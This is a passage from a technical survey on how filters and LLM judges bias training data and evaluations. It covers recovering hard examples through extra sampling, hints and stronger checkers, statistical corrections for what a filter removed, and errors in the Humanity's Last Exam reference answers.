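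*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares making raters pick one answer with letting them mark every answer they consider reasonable. When raters have to pick one, a rater who finds both answers reasonable looks the same as one who is sure. When they can mark both, and many mark a case as both "harmful" and "not harmful", the case is unsettled. If nearly all of them mark only "harmful" and the judge labels the case harmless, the judge is probably wrong.

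Specifying the policy settles some disputed cases. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. But judges don't always adapt this readily. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) cites an experiment in which judges given modified definitions of safety changed an average of 5% of their predictions, although following the definitions would have changed more than 15%.

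Pan and colleagues examined 39 responses on which their panel and the human majority disagreed about harm. They attributed 24 to borderline severity, 10 to cultural context and 5 to genuine errors by the judges, and concluded that most such disputes come from the task's ambiguity. That may be too generous to the judges, because a borderline case can still have a right answer. The three annotators agreed well overall, with a kappa of 0.84, but the breakdown doesn't show how many of the 39 responses they disagreed on. The breakdown may also be incomplete, since agreement of 89.6% on 500 responses implies 52 disputes.

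*Paved with True Intents* (2026) provides better evidence that borderline safety cases often have a usable answer. In that study, people relabelled prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. They agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.55), but replacing the original labels with theirs raised classifiers' average F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811. The gain is small, but it suggests that the new labels contained real information about the disputed prompts.

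Judges also err on cases where people agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on responses to adversarial prompts, which can garble a model's output. Judges that scored high on ordinary validation data did little better than chance on these responses. A high score on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that a judge is reliable on adversarial prompts.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in models that judge software engineering work. On code summaries whose content three people had scored identically, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had Krippendorff's alphas of only 0.52 to 0.68 with the human score (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

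A judge that agrees with people more than they agree with each other on disputed cases is not necessarily better than a person. On the most disputed summaries, judges seemed to do better than people. GPT-4 Turbo's alpha with the median human score was 0.41 to 0.45, while the people's alpha with each other was close to zero. But He and colleagues had selected these summaries because the people disagreed about them, which guarantees low agreement among the people but not between them and the judge. To test whether this selection explained the judge's lead, they put one person in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed. That person also appeared to beat the others, by more than GPT-4 Turbo did on the same summaries.

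### Rankings and rare harm

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that inconsistency matters less than most researchers think. They study judges that compare two texts at a time to produce a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such comparisons into a ranking, each text has a strength *θ*, and text *i* beats text *j* with probability

*1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))*

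Reversing a verdict changes its log probability by the difference between the two texts' strengths. If the texts are almost equally good, both verdicts are about equally likely, so a reversal does little harm to the ranking, and random reversals tend to cancel out over many comparisons. A reversal between texts of very different quality does more harm, and such reversals tend to push a text's score in one direction.

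Brocai and Becker had six judges rank 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand and 200 student essays by quality. They measured how often each judge kept its verdict when the two texts in a pair swapped places. Consistency on the closest pairs correlated at only 0.25 with how well the judge's ranking matched the human one, compared with 0.90 for the most distant pairs. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on 22% of the pairs of school texts and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, but their rankings were about equally accurate. The correlations are based on only 12 combinations of judge and dataset, but they fit Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for very different ones.

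This is a good reason not to rule out using a judge to rank systems just because its verdicts on close pairs are inconsistent. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more when the systems are nearly equal, as on a leaderboard of the best models.

The argument doesn't apply to finding rare harmful behaviour. A ranking combines many verdicts, so the correct ones can outweigh a few mistakes. But when a judge misses a particular harmful response, its correct verdicts on other responses don't help catch it, and asking the judge again doesn't help either if the error is consistent.

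Suppose that 2% of one model's responses are harmful and 1% of another's, and that half of each model's harmful responses are subtle ones that the judge always misses. In 10,000 responses from each model, the judge finds 100 harmful ones from the first and 50 from the second. If it raises no false alarms, it ranks the models correctly and classifies more than 99% of all the responses correctly, but it misses all 150 subtle harmful responses. The ranking could also be wrong if the subtle share differed between the models. If all of the first model's harmful responses were subtle, the judge would find none of them and rank that model as safer.

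A pilot by Reynolds had a similar result. A judge graded 54 model outputs on several questions, such as whether the model had completed the task and whether the output posed a safety risk. Its agreement with Reynolds's own labels ranged from 66.7% to 98.1% across the questions. But it matched none of the labels that marked a safety risk, and always choosing the most common label would have agreed with Reynolds more often on that question. The judge also missed every partial success. Reynolds then tried three judge models, with and without extra information, and none identified more than 2 of the 11 partial successes. The pilot used only 18 test items and one person's labels, so it can't show how often judges miss such cases in general.

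## How can hard examples be kept in training data without keeping the errors?

If a judge misses subtle cases, a developer can't use it to find those cases among rejected training examples. Recovering them takes something the original filter lacked, such as a known answer, a stronger model, a program that computes the right output, or a person's time. The methods that can work depend largely on which of these the developer has.

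### More attempts at harder problems

If the answers are known, the developer can simply let the model keep trying. After finding that MetaMathQA had lost half of its hardest problems, Tong and colleagues built two datasets of their own by rejection sampling. Instead of fixing the number of attempts per problem, they set a target for the number of correct responses:

- *Uniform* samples responses to each problem until 40 are correct.
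- *Prop2Diff* sets a target proportional to the problem's failure rate, up to 192 correct responses for the hardest problems. It also aims for at least one response to every easy problem.

Both stop after a maximum number of attempts, so that a nearly impossible problem doesn't use up the budget, and keep any correct responses they have found by then.

The table shows the expected numbers for three invented problems, ignoring the cap. Plain rejection sampling makes 119 attempts at each problem, which produces the same total of 120 correct responses as Uniform.

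| Pass rate | Plain: correct | Uniform: correct | Uniform: attempts | Prop2Diff: correct | Prop2Diff: attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 107 | 40 | 44 | 19 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 40 | 400 | 173 | 1,730 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 40 | 4,000 | 190 | 19,000 |

Uniform needs about 12 times as many attempts as plain sampling, and 90% of them go to the hardest problem. With a cap of 2,048 attempts, that problem would get about 20 correct responses.

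Tong and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter math model to generate about 590,000 responses with each method, including plain rejection sampling. They trained four models on each dataset. The scores are averages over six math tests.

| Model | Plain | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
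| Llama 3 70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The datasets used the same source problems and generator and were nearly the same size, so this is good evidence that weighting the mixture toward responses to easy problems limits models' performance. The two stronger models gained only about a point. Tong and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned most of what they could from the problems, in which case new problems would help more than new solutions to old ones. Prop2Diff also lowered every model's score on GSM8K, the easiest test, by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

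Getting one correct response to each hard problem isn't enough. When Tong and colleagues added that guarantee to plain sampling, scores on the MATH test barely improved. With small datasets, however, guaranteeing one response to each easy problem raised GSM8K scores by about 8 points.

Most of the computing time goes to the last few problems. To reach the target for more than 95% of problems, the team sampled about 150 million responses, which took 160 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor. They estimate that reaching it for 90% would have taken about 5 million responses for Uniform and a little over 15 million for Prop2Diff. At their reported speed, 15 million responses take about 18 days.

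Prop2Diff depends on the answers being right. A mislabelled problem has a failure rate near 100%, so Prop2Diff would give it one of the highest targets and keep sampling longest for responses that match the wrong label. Even when the answers are right, faulty reasoning makes up a larger share of the accepted responses to hard problems. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by sound reasoning in 1% of its attempts and by faulty reasoning in another 1%. About half of the responses that pass the check will contain faulty reasoning, however many attempts the model makes. If sound reasoning succeeds in 90% of attempts and faulty reasoning still succeeds in 1%, the faulty share is about 1%.

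### Hints

A hint makes each attempt more likely to succeed. In *STaR* (2022), a model first tries to solve each problem unaided. When it fails, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes an explanation that leads to it. The method trains the model on both the successful unaided solutions and the hinted ones, then repeats the process with the improved model.

Working backwards from an answer is often easier than finding it, but giving the model the answer as a hint makes the check much weaker. The check compares only final answers, so a model that copies the hint will pass as easily with a bad explanation as with a good one. Bad explanations can also pass without hints when guessing often succeeds. On yes-or-no questions, for example, *STaR* produced many poor explanations, and the paper leaves open how to filter them out.

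Ding and colleagues compared four kinds of hint, which they gave only on problems that the model got right less than half the time:

- The model sees the final answer, as in *STaR*.
- The model sees a full reference solution.
- After a wrong attempt, a larger model (Llama 3 70B) that has the reference solution explains the mistake, and the smaller model tries again.
- The model sees the first steps of the reference solution, and gets more of them if it keeps failing.

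The table gives averages over the four models whose results with extra attempts appeared earlier. Each model's score is an average over three mathematics tests.

| Help on hard problems | Responses sampled | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 million | 66% | 34.0 |
| Up to 64 more attempts | 0.87 million | 84% | 36.0 |
| Final answer | 0.33 million | 99% | 36.0 |
| Full solution | 0.31 million | 99.8% | 36.6 |
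| Feedback from a larger model | 0.32 million | 97% | 37.3 |
| First steps of the solution | 0.34 million | 88% | 38.5 |

All four kinds of hint needed less than half as many responses as the extra attempts. But the number of problems solved was a poor predictor of the data's value. When shown the final answer, the models "solved" nearly every problem but scored no better than with extra attempts. They solved the fewest problems when shown the first steps, but that hint led to the highest score.

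One likely reason is that a model given only the first steps still has to work out the rest. Models that saw the full solution tended to write fewer steps than it contained, and sometimes skipped essential ones. Final answers also did little for a weak model, raising the score over plain self-training by 0.6 points for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 points for one with 13 billion.

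A solve rate of 99.8% is also a warning sign. If more than 0.2% of the reference answers were wrong, some of the accepted solutions must reach a wrong answer. The risk is far greater with synthetic labels, because hints would lead the model to write a plausible argument for almost every error in the dataset. Hints are therefore safest when people have checked the answers. If someone has written out partial solutions, those look like better hints than final answers.

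### Better tests and looser thresholds

Generated programming problems seldom come with a trusted solution. Model-written tests are used instead, but many of them are flawed. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* examined two remedies: writing better tests and accepting programs that fail some tests.

The researchers had a model write three kinds of test. For minimal tests, it was given only the problem. For structured tests, it was also given a candidate solution and the minimal tests, and had to look for cases those tests had missed. For contrastive tests, it was given several candidate solutions and had to write tests that at least one of them would fail. With equal amounts of training data, and a filter that required programs to pass every test, structured tests led to scores 3 points higher than minimal ones. Contrastive tests added another point, but they are risky because if all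 the candidate solutions are correct, any test that one of them fails must be wrong.

In a separate experiment, the researchers lowered the share of tests that a program had to pass from 100% to as little as 10%. Thresholds of 60% to 80% gave the best results in most programming languages. An example shows why a lower threshold can help with hard problems, and why it needs good tests. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there are four independent tests, and a correct program passes each one 95% of the time on an easy problem and 70% of the time on a hard one. A wrong program passes a weak test 70% of the time and a strong test 30% of the time.

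| Program | Passes all four | Passes at least three |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy problem | 81% | 99% |
| Correct, hard problem | 24% | 65% |
| Wrong, weak tests | 24% | 65% |
| Wrong, strong tests | 1% | 8% |

Requiring three passes instead of four cuts the advantage of easy problems over hard ones from 3.4 times to 1.5 times. But when the tests are weak, wrong programs pass the filter as often as correct solutions to hard problems.

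The experiments fit this pattern. On LBPP, a difficult coding benchmark, lowering the threshold to 70% lowered scores by half a point when the tests were minimal, but raised them by about a point when the tests were structured and by less when they were contrastive. These differences are small, even as averages over three training runs, and they don't show how many of the additional programs were correct. There is further evidence for a looser threshold, since the harder training set that raised scores by 6 points also depended on one.

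Using several models to write the tests had mixed results. Compared with the same number of tests from one model, tests from three models raised scores by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java, but lowered them by 1 point in Python and 0.1 in JavaScript. A second or third model may write tests that catch bugs the first one missed, but it also adds its own mistakes.

Even tests that a known solution passes can be poor. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a project on training software agents, started with 17,861 tasks that had passed an automated check of their tests. A model judge with access to privileged information then rejected 30.0% of them because the tests were too loose, and found the tests over-restrictive in another 17.6%. It also rewrote the task description for 16.4% of tasks that were otherwise sound. Rewriting is a useful alternative to rejection when a description leaves out something that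 the tests require. Even an excellent programmer would fail such a task, but adding the missing detail makes it valid.

### Checking validity and difficulty separately

Developers often want to remove examples that are too easy as well as ones that are wrong. Filtering by pass rate alone can't do both well. Havrilla and colleagues' lower limit on pass rates, for example, removed valid hard problems along with mislabelled ones. Developers can instead use one check for whether an example is valid and another for whether the model can still learn from it. This avoids the bias toward easy cases only if the validity check doesn't depend on the model's ability to solve the problem.

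Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, used two separate checks that relied on nearly the same model. Small Gemma 4 models wrote questions from topic names, each with a worked solution and an answer. In the validity check, the generator answered the question again without seeing its earlier work, then answered a paraphrase of the question, and both answers had to match the original answer. In the second check, the model being trained answered the question several times, and the team dropped the question if every answer matched.

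The validity check brings the bias back. Suppose a question has the right label, the generator and the model in training both have pass rate *p*, and all their answers are independent. With *G* answers in the second check, the question survives with probability

*p²(1 − p^G)*

If *G* is 8, this is 1% for a pass rate of 0.1, 25% for 0.5 and 8% for 0.99, with a peak of 54% at about 0.82. The two checks together are therefore most likely to keep questions that the model usually gets right. They remove trivial questions but don't bring back the hard ones. The real filter probably keeps somewhat more of the moderately hard questions, because the generator answered at a low temperature, which makes a model stick closely to its most likely answer. A question with a pass rate of 0.4 can then survive if no wrong answer is more common than the right one.

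The second check also removes questions whose label is a wrong answer that the model gives every time, because those questions look fully solved. An error that the model repeats most of the time, but not every time, can still pass both checks, and Sick and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors get into the training data.

Both checks still helped. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smaller model scored 37.5% before training and 42.7% after training on unfiltered questions. The validity check raised this to 45.4%, and removing questions the model already answered reliably raised it to 47.7%.

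The training method may matter as much for hard examples as the filter does. Sick and colleagues trained a student model to match a teacher's predictions for each next word, rather than to reproduce the generated answers. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model, received each question with its solution and answer, while the student received only the question. The teacher's predictions could therefore draw on the answer but depart from it when it seemed implausible.

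To test this, the team turned off both checks and replaced three-quarters of the answers with wrong ones. The model's MMLU score fell by 1.9 points, compared with 5.7 points under ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. If wrong labels do less damage, a developer can use a looser filter and keep more hard examples. But the model's own consistent errors may do more damage than the ones the team inserted, because the teacher is likely to assign them high probability.

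The Answer-Consistency filter of Yu and colleagues starts with better information, because a model that writes a problem can choose numbers and steps it is able to handle. The model may therefore have the right answer to a problem it couldn't solve from the text alone. But the filter loses much of this advantage by comparing that answer with a majority vote, since it still discards a hard problem if a wrong answer gets the most votes.

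Generating more problems doesn't recover the ones the filter always rejects, although it can improve results. When Yu and colleagues increased the filtered set to 10,000 problems, the average score rose from 57.2% to 58.7%. At the original acceptance rate, a set that size would have required generating about 17,000 problems.

A validity check can bring back the bias even when the correct labels are available. *R3* (2025), a project on training judges, began with about 20,000 examples that had reference scores. It dropped about 6,000 because a model's predicted score differed from the reference, then about 10,000 more because a small model scored them correctly five times out of five. The first step ensured that the written reasoning led to the reference score, but it probably also removed some valid examples that were merely hard for the model that wrote the reasoning. Since the reference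 scores were known, more attempts or hints might have saved those examples.

### Giving the checker an advantage

A validity check can avoid much of the bias if the checker is stronger than the model in training or has an easier task. Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S3-R1*, did both for questions that require facts from several documents:

1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an existing dataset, had it answer each question five times, and selected the 10,000 questions with the worst results. Their measure was the average score minus the variance, so it penalised unreliable answers as well as wrong ones.
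2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, wrote a new and different question from the documents behind each of these.
3. Gemini answered the new question twice, once from the correct documents and once from the top 40 results of a keyword search.
4. The team kept the question if the two answers overlapped enough.

In training, the smaller model had to find the evidence itself, using at most five searches that returned five documents each. A question could therefore be easy for Gemini to check but hard for the smaller model to answer.

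The filter is still biased, but the bias depends on the abilities of Gemini and the search engine. The filter removes questions that Gemini can't answer consistently and questions whose evidence a keyword search can't find. The team wanted to remove the second kind, because the smaller model had to use the same search engine. Wrong answers can also pass if Gemini gives them consistently. An unanswerable question could pass too, if Gemini replied both times that the documents held no answer and no other step removed it.

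Adding the new questions to the original training data raised the share of exactly correct answers on all four test sets. The gain was 2.8 points on the test set the model had trained for and 4.2 to 9.7 points on the other three. It was generally larger for questions that required more documents. On CofCA, one of those three, when the model had eight attempts at each question, the gain was 4.5 points for questions that needed two documents and 10.9 points for those that needed four.

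More data could explain some of this, but Goel and colleagues also tested two other sets of synthetic questions. Questions based on randomly chosen originals helped less, and training on them became unstable after about 300 steps. Hard questions that had skipped the validity check also gave worse results, so both the difficulty of the source questions and the check seem to matter. The method also needs some real data, because a model trained only on the synthetic questions made no progress.

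Running a program can almost completely separate whether an example is valid from how hard it is. In *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what short Python programs do. A language model wrote the programs and some of the inputs, but the correct outputs came from running the code. After removing cases that crashed, took too long or produced very long outputs, the team had 393,000 examples. A 7-billion-parameter model then tried each one ten times, and the team kept the 119,358 that the model got right at most three times.

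That set includes examples the model never got right, which an agreement filter would always have discarded. Their labels are as reliable as those of the easy examples because no model had to work them out. In a smaller experiment with 15,000 examples, Tang and colleagues found that this difficulty filter improved results on two benchmarks.

Some bias probably remains, since programs that run for a long time or print a lot may be harder than average. Training also began with explanations from a larger model, which the team selected by rejection sampling, so that stage favoured programs the larger model could follow. The approach works only when a computer can produce the answer, so it can't label an essay, a medical judgement or a borderline safety request.

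### Reviewing what the filter rejected

For examples like those, someone or something has to check the rejected pool. Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on how many of the rejected examples are valid, which varies widely. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) describes one of the least rewarding cases. Annotators checked 100 rejected examples from a synthetic dataset about agents' memory, with a third person settling disagreements, and found only four that were valid.

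At that rate, reviewers would have to read 25 rejected examples to recover one valid one. Because the sample had only 100 examples, the true number could be anywhere from about 10 to 90. In other audits, reviewers had to read far fewer, about five for each valid example among the textbook statements that Zhang and colleagues' two judges rejected and about two among Chang and colleagues' rejected conversation pairs. As generators improve, the rejected pool contains fewer errors and reviewing it becomes more worthwhile.

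A filter can discard many valid examples even when the yield is low. If it rejects nine examples for every one it keeps, a 4% yield means that it discards 36 valid examples for every 100 it keeps. The audits report how many examples people read but not how long it took. A developer could review a small random sample of the rejected examples first, then decide whether the yield justifies reviewing more.

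A stronger model can separate many of the valid rejected questions from the invalid ones. In the invented pool of 1,000 questions, the filter rejected 25 valid easy questions, 210 valid hard ones and 180 invalid ones. Suppose a stronger model reviews all 415 and accepts 95% of the valid easy questions, 80% of the valid hard ones and 10% of the invalid ones.

| | After the first filter | After the stronger model's review |
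|---|---|---|
| Valid easy questions | 475 | 499 |
| Valid hard questions | 90 | 258 |
| Invalid questions | 20 | 38 |
| Valid share of the kept set | 96.6% | 95.2% |
| Hard share of the valid questions | 15.9% | 34.1% |

The review brings the share of hard questions close to its original 37.5% and lowers the validity of the kept set by only 1.4 points. If people then checked the 210 questions the stronger model accepted, 91% of them would be valid, compared with 57% of the whole rejected pool.

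The 42 hard questions that the stronger model rejects are probably the hardest, because its review is another agreement filter with a higher limit on difficulty. If it makes the same mistakes as the first model, it will also reject more valid questions than these rates suggest. Having people check a few of its rejections would help reveal this.

### Choosing by the information available

The methods differ most in what a developer must already have.

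| Information available | Suitable method | Main cost | What it can't recover or detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | More attempts at hard problems | Many more responses | Problems the model never solves |
| Known answers with written solutions | Partial solutions as hints | Writing the solutions | Faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer |
| A stronger model | Checking validity or reviewing rejections | Use of that model | Questions too hard for it, and errors it shares |
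| A program that computes the answer | Labels from execution, then a difficulty filter | Building and running the programs | Anything a program can't compute |
| Model-written tests | Stronger tests with a looser threshold | Writing and checking the tests | Bugs that the tests miss |
| Human time | Reviewing a sample or the most promising rejections | Expert labour | Cases that experts can't settle |

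A developer training a small model can often use a stronger one to avoid much of the bias at moderate cost. The developer of a leading model may have no stronger model to use. For questions that no model answers reliably and no program can check, that developer needs either an expert or a training method that tolerates uncertain labels.

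## How can an evaluation be corrected for what the filter removed?

An evaluation is easier to correct than a training set because its score is an average. A developer can estimate what that average would have been without the filter from a sample of the removed questions, or sometimes from the surviving questions alone. To train a model on the removed examples, a developer has to recover them.

### What to record

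Both estimates need records that papers seldom report. The most important is the rejected pool, since nobody can audit questions that the developer has deleted. The auditors who regenerated Perez and colleagues' model-written evaluations saved the questions their judge rejected so they could look for good ones later.

The developer also needs a record of which check each rejected question failed, what the checking models answered and how the votes split. Without it, duplicates like those in *KARL* would look like lost questions.

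Finally, the developer needs the filter's acceptance rate for each kind of question. The developer should group questions by facts known before the filter ran, such as the topic, the source or the number of steps the generator was told to include. Grouping them by the checking model's difficulty ratings would bring the filter's mistakes into the correction.

### Weighting the questions that survive

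In the invented pool of 1,000 questions, the filter kept 475 of the 500 valid easy questions and 90 of the 300 valid hard ones, which raised one model's score on valid questions from 74.4% to 86.2%. If a pool contains *N* questions of some kind and the filter accepts them at rate *a*, about *aN* survive. Dividing the survivors by *a* gives *N* again, so each survivor should count 1/*a* times. Here an easy question counts 1/0.95, or 1.05 times, and a hard one 1/0.30, or 3.33 times. The model answers 95% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones, so its weighted score is

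*(500 × 0.95 + 300 × 0.40) / (500 + 300) = 74.4%*

Survey statisticians use the same correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when some people are less likely than others to end up in a sample.

Weighting makes the score less precise, because a few hard questions now account for much of it. A standard formula for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives about 419, so the 565 valid questions provide about as much precision as 419 equally weighted ones. If the acceptance rate for hard questions were 0.05, only 15 would survive and each would count 20 times. The 490 valid questions in that test would then provide about as much precision as 98 equally weighted ones.

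Weighting also magnifies errors that the filter missed. The filter kept 20 invalid questions. If they all look hard, each also counts 3.33 times, and if the model is marked wrong on all of them, its weighted score falls to 68.7%. People should therefore check the surviving hard questions before they are weighted.

Weighting can't restore a kind of question that the filter never accepts, because no questions of that kind survive to be weighted. Suppose that 100 of the 300 hard questions never pass and the other 200 pass 45% of the time. The average acceptance rate is still 0.30, and 90 hard questions still survive. If the model correctly answers 10% of the questions that never pass and 55% of the other hard questions, its true score is still 74.4%, but weighting by the average rate gives 80%. Using a separate rate for each group doesn't help, since the first group has no survivors.

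The rates must also be estimated from something other than the filter's verdicts. A developer who treats every rejected question as invalid will conclude that the filter accepts 100% of valid questions, and all the weights will equal 1. Reusing the answers that the filter checked also biases the estimates. A question with a true pass rate of 0.3 that survived a one-answer round trip has an observed pass rate of 1, so estimating its true rate requires fresh answers. Another option is to take questions that people have validated, run them through the filter, and count how many pass, as Tang and Qu did with their sentence pairs. The resulting rates apply to the generated questions only if the validated ones resemble them.

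### Checking a sample of the rejected questions

An audit avoids most of these difficulties. The developer draws 100 of the 415 rejected questions at random and has people decide which are valid, without telling them how the models voted. About 57 will be valid. The tested model then answers those 57 and gets about 46% right.

If 57% of the sample is valid, the rejected pool contains about 235 valid questions. Combining them with the 565 valid questions that the filter kept gives

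*(565 × 86.2% + 235 × 45.9%) / 800 = 74.4%*

A score based on 57 questions has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of 6.6 points. But valid questions that the filter rejected make up only 29% of all valid questions, so this error adds about 2 points of uncertainty to the overall score. Uncertainty about how many rejected questions are valid adds very little more.

This method doesn't require acceptance rates or a measure of difficulty. It also covers questions that the filter never accepts, because they are all in the rejected pool. In the example with 100 such questions, a random audit would again give 74.4% on average.

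The rejected questions are also where models differ most. The table adds the better model from the earlier example.

| | Kept | Rejected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid questions | 565 | 235 | 800 |
| First model | 86.2% | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| Better model | 92.7% | 72.9% | 86.9% |
| Gap | 6.5 points | 27.0 points | 12.5 points |

A developer who can validate only a few dozen more questions will therefore learn more about how these models differ by drawing them from the rejected pool than from the kept one.

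### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have also met this problem. Doctors usually confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy only when a cheaper test looks abnormal, so they rarely find out which patients with normal results were ill. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this verification bias in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 imaginary patients scanned for cancer.

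| Scan | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy. If patients without a biopsy had cancer at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result, there were about 117 cancers in total, and the scan detected 67 of them, or 57%.

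An agreement filter corresponds to the scan, human review to the biopsy, and a valid question to a cancer. In the pool of 1,000, the filter keeps 565 of the 800 valid questions, a sensitivity of 71%. Reviewing only the kept questions would not reveal that sensitivity.

The correction assumes that only the scan result influences who gets a biopsy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that the estimates are wrong when doctors also consider other information about the patient. Reviewers of rejected questions could cause the same error by skipping long questions or picking those that look promising. If they skip the hardest questions, the corrected score will still be too high.

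Researchers have extended the method to patients who take several tests, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for three tests. A filter with three checks needs the same kind of correction, with a separate estimate for each combination of passes and failures. The developer can make these estimates only if they recorded which checks each question failed.

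The correction becomes unreliable when reviewers find very few missed cases. With two cancers among the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans, the corrected sensitivity is 77%; with one it is 87%, and with none it is 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated 5,000 patients, of whom 10% had the definitive test. The corrected estimates of the accuracy of the test being evaluated varied about as much as they would in a fully verified study of 100 patients.

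An audit of a low-yield filter can have the same weakness. Suppose a filter keeps 1,000 valid questions and rejects 9,000 others, and reviewers find four valid ones in a sample of 100 rejections, as they did for the dataset about agents' memory. The estimated loss is 360 questions, or 26% of the valid ones. Finding one fewer or one more in the sample would change that percentage to 21% or 31%. A model's score on the four questions is also a very poor guide to its score on the other 356.

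### Combining people with a judge

A developer can get more out of a small human sample by adding a judge's labels for everything else. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two like this:

*judge's average over all items + average of (human label − judge's label) over the checked items*

The second term measures the judge's bias and removes it. If the checked items are a random sample, even a very inaccurate judge won't bias the result, though a worse judge makes the estimate less precise.

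The stronger model that reviewed the 415 rejected questions in the previous section accepted about 210 of them, or 50.5%, although 56.6% were valid. If people check 100 of these questions at random, they will find on average that the model's figure is 6.1 points too low, and adding that difference gives 56.6%. The human labels alone would give the same answer on average, with a standard error of 5.0 points. Adding the model's labels reduces the standard error to 3.8 points, about what people could achieve alone by checking 170 questions.

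The method works equally well for scoring a model's responses, and it would correct judge evaluations that leave out disputed cases. The developer keeps every case, has the judge label them all, and has people label a random sample that includes the disputed ones. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the idea to rankings. However, *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) proves that corrections of this kind can at best halve the number of human labels required if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, which is usually the case when a developer tests a leading model.

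Active testing reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which items people check. The developer gives some items a higher chance of selection, perhaps those where the judge seems least reliable, and weights each checked item by the inverse of its chance. The weighting is the same as before, but now the developer sets the chances and can keep them all above zero. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) studies how to divide a budget between cheap and expensive ratings.

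Giving questions very uneven chances of being checked brings back the instability that Cronin and Vickers found. If people check half of the 210 questions that the stronger model accepted and a tenth of the 205 it rejected, they will find only about four valid questions among the rejected ones, and each of those will count ten times.

### Selecting questions that models fail

Some developers avoid easy tests by doing the reverse of agreement filtering and keeping only what models get wrong. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 public questions on expert academic subjects that appeared in early 2025. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe how they chose them:

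1. Contributors, mostly academics, wrote questions with answers and competed for prizes from a pool of $500,000.
2. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, tried each question. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one succeeded.
3. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts passed this test. Expert reviewers and the organisers then narrowed them down.

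This keeps hard questions, but it also keeps wrong answers. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly appears to fail. Suppose that a share *e* of the submissions have wrong answers and all of these defeat the models, while a share *h* of the correct submissions also defeat them. Wrong answers then make up

*e / [e + (1 − e)h]*

of the questions that pass. About 19% of the attempts passed, so a 3% error rate among the submissions would have been enough to make 16% of the survivors wrong, before any human review. The problem gets worse as models improve. If the models failed only 5% of the correct questions, the same 3% would grow to 38%. Applied to the pool of 1,000, failure-based selection would keep the 415 questions that the agreement filter rejects, and 43% of those are invalid.

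Human review could have removed these errors, but the organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify the full solution to every question. They later had students from leading US universities solve samples of 200 questions, and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. For a subset on biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%. FutureHouse, a research organisation, had estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong. The organisers attribute much of the difference to method, because their figure for the subset rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question.

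*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that later checks found incorrect or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question about metal fatigue depended on the assumed maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chose it would be marked wrong.

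In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. They judged 668 questions sound as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the 1,143 needed changes only to the written solution, which doesn't affect scores. The table shows how accurately three of the models they tested answered the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed.

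| Model | All, original | All, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |

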